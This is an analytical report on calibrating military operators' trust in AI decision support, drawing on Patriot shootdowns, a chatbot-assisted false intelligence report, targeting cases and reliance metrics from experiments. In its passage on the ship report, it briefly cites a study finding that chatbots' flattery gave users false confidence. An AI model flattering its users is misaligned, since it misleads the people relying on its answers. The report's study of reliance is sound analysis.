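# Calibrating Operators' Trust in AI Decision Support in Military Coalition Operations

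## Trust in AI tools and the coalition setting

Trust calibration is the process of matching a person's trust in a machine to what the machine can do. Early research on it dealt with autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers. Armed forces now face the same problem with AI tools, meaning AI software that classifies, predicts or recommends something for a person who makes the decision. The operator is the person making that decision, such as an analyst, a crew member or a commander. Operators who trust a tool too much act on its mistakes, while those who trust it too little discard correct answers. Both errors are harder to avoid in a coalition, where the forces of several states operate together with different equipment, rules and secrecy limits. An operator there may have to judge a tool that another country built and that nobody on the staff has used.

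### What the tools do

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a military AI decision support system as software with six functions. It organises many kinds of data into a common store, then selects what each user needs for their job. An air defender might get a list of airborne objects that could be threats and the friendly units able to intercept them, while a logistics planner might get a list of the units most likely to run out of ammunition. Users can also build their own displays and reports. The software automates some of the steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending orders, shares the store with other staffs, and connects to older systems so that nobody has to retype data.

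The best-known example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, without much success. By 2022, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recount, 20 people using Maven were doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences. The Pentagon's AI chief claimed that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). It is now also used for supply chains, force readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, a report on the same official's remarks. Ukraine has a system called Delta, and Israel has used one called Gospel to generate targeting recommendations.

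Usually the software recommends and a human decides. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such tools. They argue that the tools have escaped close scrutiny because officials wrongly assume that humans keep their full role in the decision. Whether humans do keep it depends a good deal on how well they can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

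### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most later work builds on *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, the behaviour it influences. They define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They link trust to reliance through a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow.

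Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, define trust more narrowly, as how far the operator believes that the tool's outputs are correct or useful for the current task and situation. This definition omits some of the psychology of trust, but it allows an operator's trust to be compared with the tool's actual performance, and so with its trustworthiness, the degree to which the tool warrants trust.

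Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can differ even in a single decision. Suppose an analyst has a couple of minutes to tell a ship's captain whether a radar contact is a fishing boat or a fast attack craft. The AI tool labels it a fishing boat. She has seen the tool make several mistakes this week and gives it at most an even chance of being right, but she has no time to get a second sensor onto the contact, so she passes the label on. She relies on the tool completely despite trusting it little, and anyone who saw only the log of her decisions would wrongly conclude that she trusts it. If the tool is right nine times in ten on contacts of this kind, it is highly trustworthy, and she was right to pass the label on despite her doubts.

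Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned about this kind of time pressure, saying that AI targeting may outpace human checking (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Time pressure can also prevent reliance, as with the operators Lee and See mention who trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. Reliance is therefore sometimes poor evidence of trust, and it can be sensible even where trust is low. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, points to cases in which people do well to hand a task to an AI that performs it worse than they would, because doing so frees their attention for something more important.

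### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Lee and See plot calibration on a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, exceeds it above the diagonal (over-trust), and falls short of it below (under-trust, which they call distrust). They also define resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability; someone with poor resolution trusts an excellent machine and a mediocre one about equally. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the machine, or its capability at a particular moment.

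Specificity matters because trust that is well calibrated on average can still be wrong in particular conditions. For example, a tool might identify vehicles correctly 95% of the time by day and 55% of the time by night, for an average of 75% across equal numbers of day and night images. An operator who expects 75% accuracy at all hours has perfectly calibrated trust on average, but underestimates the tool's accuracy by 20 points during the day and overestimates it by 20 points at night.

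Lee and See describe the behaviour that follows from badly matched trust using two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers.

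Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and in particular to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches 95% of threats and sounds wrongly for 5% of harmless contacts, and one contact in a hundred is a threat. In 10,000 contacts, it will sound 95 times for a real threat and 495 times for a harmless contact. An operator who stops reacting quickly to the alarm has correctly learned that it is usually wrong, even though 95 of the warnings are real. It would be odd to blame only the operator for that.

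Good calibration does not guarantee good decisions, either. The National Academies cite experiments with conflicting results, and one explanation is that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. Knowing that the tool is probably wrong helps operators only if they have a better answer or can get one.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

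Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it and using one's own judgement. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. More accurate machines do not eliminate the problem, because people get little practice in spotting the errors of a tool that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more such errors with automation of constantly high accuracy than with automation whose accuracy varied.

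*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the opposite tendency its name. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real past applicants had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result each time, some made the forecasts themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. The model forecast more accurately than the participants, but those who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people forgiving a human error more readily than the same error from a machine. For example, a driver may stop using a satnav that picks a slow detour, but shrug off picking the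 same detour themselves.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to military staff. Tomsett and colleagues mention conflicting experiments, some of which suggest that only expert forecasters show the aversion, while lay people lean towards the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues offer more direct evidence from 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, whom they compared with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a supposed AI or human analyst. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets showed less automation bias, switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. But they failed to follow correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials against 45.1%. These last two figures probably overstate aversion, since the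 study could not separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Still, the results suggest that a remedy for one error may not reduce the other.

A person using an unfamiliar tool can trust it too much and, soon afterwards, too little. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, describe a common assumption that a machine is close to perfect when people have never seen it work. The first error they see destroys that trust, and better performance can restore only part of it.

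### Why a coalition is different

Coalitions often cannot choose their tools, train on them for months and let operators find out where they fail, as a single force can. This problem was central to the Distributed Analytics and Information Science International Technology Alliance (DAIS-ITA), a US and UK research programme that brought together the two countries' defence laboratories, IBM and several universities. The programme's summary, *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, states the military requirement that operators quickly grasp what partners' AI systems can and cannot do, since they will encounter those systems during operations.

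Tomsett and colleagues, who worked within the alliance, explain why. A coalition may form at short notice to meet a fast-changing threat. Its AI tools belong to different partners and run on small devices near the front, over a slow and unreliable network. The tools an analyst can reach therefore depend on location, the state of the network and whose task currently has priority. The data are also scarce and differ from the data the partners used to train the tools. Analysts may have no chance to practise beforehand and few cases to learn from on the job.

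According to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*, NATO officials have acknowledged that member states apply different confidence thresholds and operational rules to their AI systems, so two allies may interpret the same data differently. An operator who has learned what "probable" means on their own country's system may wrongly assume it means the same on an ally's.

NATO already has its own version of Maven, and the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) describes experiments with Canada and the United Kingdom on AI support for battle management. In one of them, six industry teams worked alongside coalition operators in Las Vegas, according to ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint*.

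Users ordinarily learn a tool's error boundary, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong, by seeing many cases with feedback. In a coalition, that boundary may shift when the tool or the terrain changes. Tomsett and colleagues therefore argue for what they call rapid trust calibration, in which operators set their trust quickly and adjust it case by case, without long experience of the tool. To make up for that missing experience, they propose that the tool provide reasons and an uncertainty estimate for each output. They illustrate this with a vehicle recognition scenario, but this is a position paper and does not test the proposal on operators.

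### The adaptive loop

Tomsett and colleagues concentrate on information that flows from tool to operator. As a longer-term goal they name communication in both directions, with software that assesses its human partner's knowledge and biases and changes how it communicates to suit. The National Academies favour a related property, responsivity, meaning the degree to which automation adapts to the person and the situation. Applied to trust, the idea becomes a loop, which a program can run alongside the AI tool:

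1. Estimate how likely the tool is to be right in the present conditions.
2. Observe what the operator does with its output, for instance whether he accepts it at once, checks it or overrides it.
3. Compare the two. Quick acceptance of a tool that is probably wrong points to over-trust, and repeated rejection of one that is probably right points to under-trust.
4. If they do not match, show a trust calibration cue, a signal that prompts the operator to assess the tool afresh.
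5. Observe again, and withdraw the cue or try another depending on what the operator now does.

Suppose an analyst has accepted eight labels in a row from an ally's image classifier, each within two seconds. Meanwhile, the drone supplying the images has moved from open desert to forest, and the program's estimate of the classifier's accuracy has dropped from 90% to 60%. He receives a message explaining this. If he opens the next image to check it himself, the message has worked. If he keeps accepting labels at the same pace, the program can follow up with something harder to ignore.

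The usual alternative is a display that always shows the same kind of information, such as a confidence percentage beside every label. It is simpler to build, and because it does not assess the operator, it cannot get that assessment wrong. But it shows the same number to analysts who trust the tool too much and those who trust it too little. Both may stop reading the number after dozens of labels, and the display cannot detect this.

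The loop's advantage depends on estimates of the tool's reliability and the operator's trust. If the reliability estimate is wrong, a prompt can lead a well-calibrated operator to abandon a correct decision. The trust estimate has to come largely from behaviour, which can mislead. The analyst who had two minutes to identify a radar contact followed a reliable tool, so the program would have detected no mismatch and given no prompt. Her under-trust would have shown only on a quieter day, when she had time to overrule the tool.

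## How misplaced trust has shown itself in military use

One of the best-documented cases of over-trust in a coalition predates today's AI tools and involves Patriot, a US air defence system. Patriot tracks objects on radar, classifies them by programmed rules, and fires missiles at threats, either automatically or when an operator approves. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Like an analyst using an AI tool, the crews had little time to decide whether to believe a computer's label.

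### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

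The IFF check was much weaker than the battery crew knew. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and no cockpit warning alerted the aircrew. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of which aircraft were flying where. The classification rules were also very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado matched them.

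The crew could also have waited. The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms.

How much of this was over-trust is debatable. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives automation more weight. It says the automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the accident, though working safeguards elsewhere might have prevented it. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) blames poor contact between military users and software contractors during development. In one Patriot failure that Ding describes, the computer tracked missiles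 less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had already written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without a restart. More sceptical operators might not have noticed such a fault.

Patriot's record against missiles may explain why crews found the system so convincing. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The units also shot down two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of their 11 engagements was against a friend. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, so the loss rate per sortie was only about one in 20,000. The Army had prepared its crews for heavy missile attacks, in which most alarms would be real, but sent them to a war with thousands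 of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

### The F-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They ordered units to put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a human stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, studied the shootdowns for the Army.

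Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant that the units should prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the missile homed in on an F-18 instead. The Register (2004) gives the date as 2 April and names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White.

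Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the units were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The officer may therefore have had sensible doubts about the track and still lost control of what happened next, which is different from believing a false label. The commanders' second look depended on everyone remembering how two settings interacted.

Hawley blames the Army for both losses. He argues that self-congratulation over Patriot's use against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in automatic mode. He had warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he is hardly neutral, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system. The Army later taught crews how to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley says similar incidents still occurred in tests of new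 software, especially when events did not go as expected.

### Too little trust

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that authorisation. In Hawley's view, the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight and did no harm only because no more ballistic missiles came.

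The Air Force's new rule was an understandable but blunt correction. Patriot had done well against real ballistic missiles and badly at telling friendly aircraft from threats, yet the rule restricted both uses. But the track that led to the loss of the F-18 was itself thought to be a ballistic missile, so exempting ballistic missiles would have left that danger in place.

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the US Navy's use of a similar system, Aegis. The Army's guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, whereas the Navy has several sailors help to identify a contact, even when Aegis could do so alone. This preference for human judgement did not prevent a worse disaster in 1988, when the USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian ships, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The crew reported a descending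 military aircraft, although Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian one.

Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct output and substituted their own judgement. CSET says, more cautiously, that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The remedy depends on which account is right. If the crew saw the correct altitude and disbelieved it, they needed a reason to trust Aegis more, but if they never took it in, they needed someone or something to point it out on the screen.

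### The Chinese ship report

In a more recent case, an intelligence report circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported in September that the report was false and that an AI chatbot had helped to produce it (Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources (The Straits Times (2026), in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*), and the Pentagon has not confirmed it.

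The error passed through several stages, which Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* sets out:

1. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again, this time to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
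4. The military planned to put armed personnel aboard the ship, and aircraft took off.

According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, officials examined the underlying information only shortly before the planned boarding and called off the operation. Nobody has said publicly how they found the error, what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

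Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but it assumes the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it. The analyst may have checked it badly or against the same misleading material. Research on other chatbot users does make Keating's reading more likely. Defense One (2026) reports a Wharton study in which users scrutinised results less and less, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. A Princeton study found that chatbots' flattery gave users false confidence.

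The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. An experienced officer who recognizes a chatbot's answer might ask where it came from, but once the answer is in the standard format, it looks like any other intelligence report. The officers who planned the boarding may not have known that they were relying on AI at all. If so, they were trusting the report and the analyst behind it, not AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

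### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that the likely cause was outdated data in the targeting system. The military was using Maven in the campaign. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

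Public evidence does not establish that anyone deferred to Maven in choosing the school. It does not show whether the software recommended the school, what the person who approved the strike looked at, or whether slower work by hand would have caught the mistake. An old entry in a target list can mislead people who use no AI at all. The pace of 1,000 targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, suggests that reviews may have been rushed. But many people work in parallel and can prepare targets in advance, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

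Keating also relays a Bloomberg report that Palantir, the company behind Maven, upgraded the software afterwards so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. If old data caused the strike, this change is sensible and could make Maven more reliable. But it does not help operators notice when Maven is wrong, and they might even check less, believing the software has already checked.

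A dispute about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, shows how hard it is to infer trust from reliance. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a rubber stamp for Lavender, despite evidence that as many as 10% of its identifications were wrong. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of soldiers having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, soldiers who approved doubtful targets may have been following policy, and prompting them to reconsider would not have changed that policy.

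### Experiments

Accidents become known because they end badly, so they cannot show how often operators misjudge a tool. To measure that, researchers need to control when the tool's advice is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including US allies such as Britain and Japan, as well as China and Russia.

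Participants did the same aircraft identification task that Kahn and colleagues later gave to West Point cadets. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human, and could keep their first answer or switch. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained and others as still in testing. They also randomised whether the advice was right.

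Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. The results fit that pattern. In their model, the chance of switching on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is less certain because few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

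These figures measure reliance, but it is harder to tell how much of it was over-reliance. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing can reasonably take advice from an AI described as well tested. Yet describing the AI as extensively tested had surprisingly little effect, raising switching by less than two percentage points.

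The description influenced the cadets more than the members of the public with whom Kahn and colleagues compared them. The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not, against 11.7% and 11.4% for the public. The cadets' response was reasonable given the information they had, but the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description. An ally's assurance that its tool has passed extensive tests might have the same effect, whether or not the tests resembled the present operation.

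The cadets' lower rate of automation bias was calculated across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also estimate how often each group followed wrong advice when it was given, adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets followed it in 8.3% of decisions and the public in 18.2%. The gap is still large, but its cause is unclear. Background in AI did not predict these errors, and the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 but the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common.

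The study's evidence of under-reliance is weaker than it first appears. It counts 229 failures to follow correct AI advice among cadets, out of 516 cases, a rate very close to the public's. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, should have received about 524 pieces of AI advice. The 516 cases therefore seem to include nearly all of the advice, even when it agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would count as averse to algorithms. The true rate of under-reliance could be much lower, and it might differ between cadets and the public.

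There is even less evidence on serving officers. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko, including a survey experiment in the US military and a study of cadets that he wrote with Robert Sparrow. They say this work shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight. People may not act on such attitudes when they have one minute to make a decision at a radar screen.

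### What a log would show

A program to detect misplaced trust would have to rely on records of what the tool displayed and what people did. For the Tornado, such a log could show the missile symbol, the unanswered IFF query and the time the crew took to fire, but it would look the same if the missile had been real. The better warning signs were the battery's missing IFF code, its lack of a data link to headquarters and the many friendly aircraft in the area. A program could have detected these before the Tornado appeared. It could not have detected what the crew believed, and even the investigators often had too little data to pin down exact causes, according to the Defense Science Board.

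In the F-18 case, a log could record that units were in automatic mode and that launchers changed from standby to ready, but not the officer's intention, which he expressed only in an ambiguous spoken order. On the *Vincennes*, the altitude data in Aegis did not match what the crew said to one another, so a program without access to their speech would have missed the discrepancy.

The chatbot's history, if anyone kept it, would show the analyst's question, the answer and the request to format the report. A program with access to the analyst's other software might also detect whether the analyst opened the original intelligence between receiving the answer and requesting the report. Neither would have a record of the officers who received the finished report, because they never used the chatbot. For Minab, a log might show the age of the target data and the time of approval, but not whether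 the person approving trusted Maven, trusted the database or had checked other sources.

The experiments avoid much of this difficulty by asking participants for an answer before giving them advice. If a participant then switches, the advice probably changed their mind. But few operators record their own view before looking at a tool's output, so an analyst who accepts a label after two seconds may be deferring to the tool or may have recognised the vehicle at once.

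## Deciding what counts as misplaced reliance

A program that monitors an operator needs a rule for deciding which behaviour is a mistake. The simplest rule, comparing the operator's trust with the tool's reliability as in Lee and See's graph, is hard to apply because logs do not record trust. Asking operators to rate their trust every few minutes would interrupt the work the tool is meant to help with.

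### Comparing the tool with the operator

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, avoid measuring trust directly by bringing in the operator's own ability. They define three quantities:

- P_auto is the probability that the tool will do a task successfully.
- P_trust is the operator's estimate of P_auto, and so their trust in the tool.
- P_man is the probability that the operator will succeed by doing the task manually.

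An operator over-trusts the tool if they think it would do better than they would, when in fact they would do better. Under-trust is the reverse. What operators think of their own ability is a fourth quantity, self-confidence, which Okamura and Yamada write as P̂_man. In symbols:

- Over-trust: P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto
- Under-trust: P_trust < P̂_man and P_man < P_auto

The program can infer the first half of each line from the operator's choice, since someone who hands a task to the tool presumably expects it to do better. The second half compares how well the operator and the tool actually perform, which tests and practice runs can estimate. In the drone simulator that Okamura and Yamada used to test the idea, automatic road inspection for potholes was 90% reliable in good weather and 50% reliable in a storm. People inspecting manually were right more than 80% of the time in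 both conditions, so leaving the job to the drone in a storm counted as over-trust.

Misjudged self-confidence can lead to a bad choice even when trust is accurate. Suppose an analyst correctly believes that a tool is right 80% of the time, but thinks she is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 70%. She keeps overruling the tool, and the program records this as under-trust. She needs to see her own results, since she already knows how reliable the tool is.

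The definition also ignores errors of trust that do not affect the choice. If the analyst believed the same tool was right 99% of the time and knew she was right 70% of the time, she would badly overestimate the tool but still be right to use it. It seems sensible not to interrupt her, though she may be slow to notice if the tool gets worse.

People in the simulator chose between the drone and themselves before seeing a result, whereas an analyst using military decision support usually sees the tool's label first and then accepts or rejects it. The comparison still works, but for the analyst P_auto should be the probability that the particular label is right, which may be far from the tool's average accuracy.

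### Counting the errors

Once researchers know the correct answers, they can count the operator's mistakes. The over-reliance rate is the share of the tool's wrong outputs that the operator accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right outputs that the operator rejects.

Suppose a tool labels vehicles as military or civilian and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Two operators use it, and whenever they reject a label they report the opposite one.

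| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right outputs accepted | 64 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Under-reliance rate | 20% | 2.5% |
| Over-reliance rate | 80% | 10% |
| Correct final decisions | 68% | 96% |

Matching the rate of acceptance to a tool's accuracy is not calibration, and it is harmful for an operator who cannot spot the tool's errors. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and an operator accepts 80% of its outputs, but accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate. The operator's rejections are then no better than random, and the operator would do better to accept everything and be right 80% of the time.

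*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out the general relationship between reliance and decision quality. If the tool's accuracy and the operator's acceptance rate are both 80%, the share of correct decisions can be anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on which outputs the operator accepts. An operator who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones should expect 68% of decisions to be correct (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), which is A's score.

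They nevertheless define over-reliance as an acceptance rate above the tool's accuracy and under-reliance as one below it, so A shows neither. To capture what these definitions miss, they also score quality from 0 for the worst possible result at a given acceptance rate to 1 for the best. A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.9. These scores are hard to compare between tools because the score for random acceptance depends on the tool's accuracy and the acceptance rate. If both were 70%, for example, random acceptance would score 0.3.

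### The operator's first answer

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer before and after seeing the advice, as Horowitz and Kahn did, and calculate two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person was wrong, the tool was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the tool was right.
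- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person was right, the tool was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the tool was wrong.

Both ratios leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that these cases do not show whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it.

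Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. With plain advice, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. When the tool also highlighted the words behind its advice, RAIR rose to 38.9%, while RSR barely changed, at 69.5%. An RSR of 71.9% means that people given plain advice switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. They seem to have been reluctant to switch at all, and showed little sign of knowing when they should. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the high RSR as a sign that these people could recognise wrong advice, but each ratio is informative only when read with the other.

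These measures are also easier to calculate in an exercise than on operations, where few operators record a first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues add that asking people for a first answer can make them stick to it.

### Misplaced reliance or poor discernment?

Operator A's problem could be relying on the tool too much, too little or in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer a way to separate these. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the tool when its answer differs from their own first answer. They compare this with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the same information and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. A person over-relies if their level is above the ideal and under-relies if it is below.

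To find out what this costs, they imagine a second ideal decision-maker who must follow the tool exactly as often as the real person does, but can choose the best cases in which to do so. If R is the ideal's expected payoff, Rm is the payoff of this restricted ideal and B is the real person's, then:

- Reliance loss = (R − Rm) / Δ
- Discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / Δ

Here Δ is how much the ideal gains over always following the tool or always keeping one's first answer, whichever does better. Reliance loss comes from following the tool too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

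Suppose A and B initially disagreed with the tool in all 100 cases, and each correct decision earns one point. If the images are clear enough to reveal every mistake, an ideal operator accepts the 80 correct labels, rejects the other 20, and scores 100. A and B also accept 80 labels each, so neither has any reliance loss. A's 32 lost points and B's 4 are all due to poor discrimination. Dividing them by Δ, which is 20, gives discrimination losses of 1.6 and 0.2.

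Now suppose the images are too blurred for anyone to tell right labels from wrong ones. The ideal then accepts every label and scores 80. A scores 68, the most that anyone accepting 80% of the labels could expect, so A's 12-point shortfall is now entirely due to under-reliance. Δ is zero here, so the loss has to stay in points. The log of A's decisions would be identical in both cases, but A needs help spotting errors in the first and should stop second-guessing the tool in the second.

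This makes the measure demanding, because someone has to estimate how much an ideal decision-maker could have discerned. Guo and colleagues calculate a generous estimate and a cautious one, and report that both support their conclusions. They reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

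A single score for appropriate reliance can hide this difference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study found no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. If the advice is usually right, people can raise the score by following all of it slightly more often.

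### When one error costs more

So far, accepting a wrong output has counted the same as rejecting a right one, which is rarely true in military work. Let p be the probability that an output is right, a the cost of accepting it if it is wrong, and r the cost of rejecting it if it is right. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and rejecting has an expected cost of p × r. The operator should therefore accept when:

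p > a / (a + r)

If accepting a wrong output is as harmful as rejecting a correct one, accepting an output is justified when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. If accepting a wrong output is nine times as harmful, the threshold rises to 90%. An output from a tool that is right 80% of the time then doesn't meet the threshold unless the operator has further reason to believe that particular output.

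With those weights, A's errors total 16 × 9 + 16 × 1 = 160 and B's total 20. Accepting everything would give a total of 180, and rejecting everything would give 80. An operator who cannot spot the tool's errors should therefore reject everything. With equal weights and the same tool accuracy, that operator should accept everything.

The threshold for accepting a label can also differ between labels from the same tool. An air defence crew that acts on a false missile warning may kill friendly aircrew, while one that believes a false "friendly" label may be hit by a missile. If rejecting a label only means a quick check with another sensor, the operator should demand more certainty before accepting it, because rejecting a correct label does little harm.

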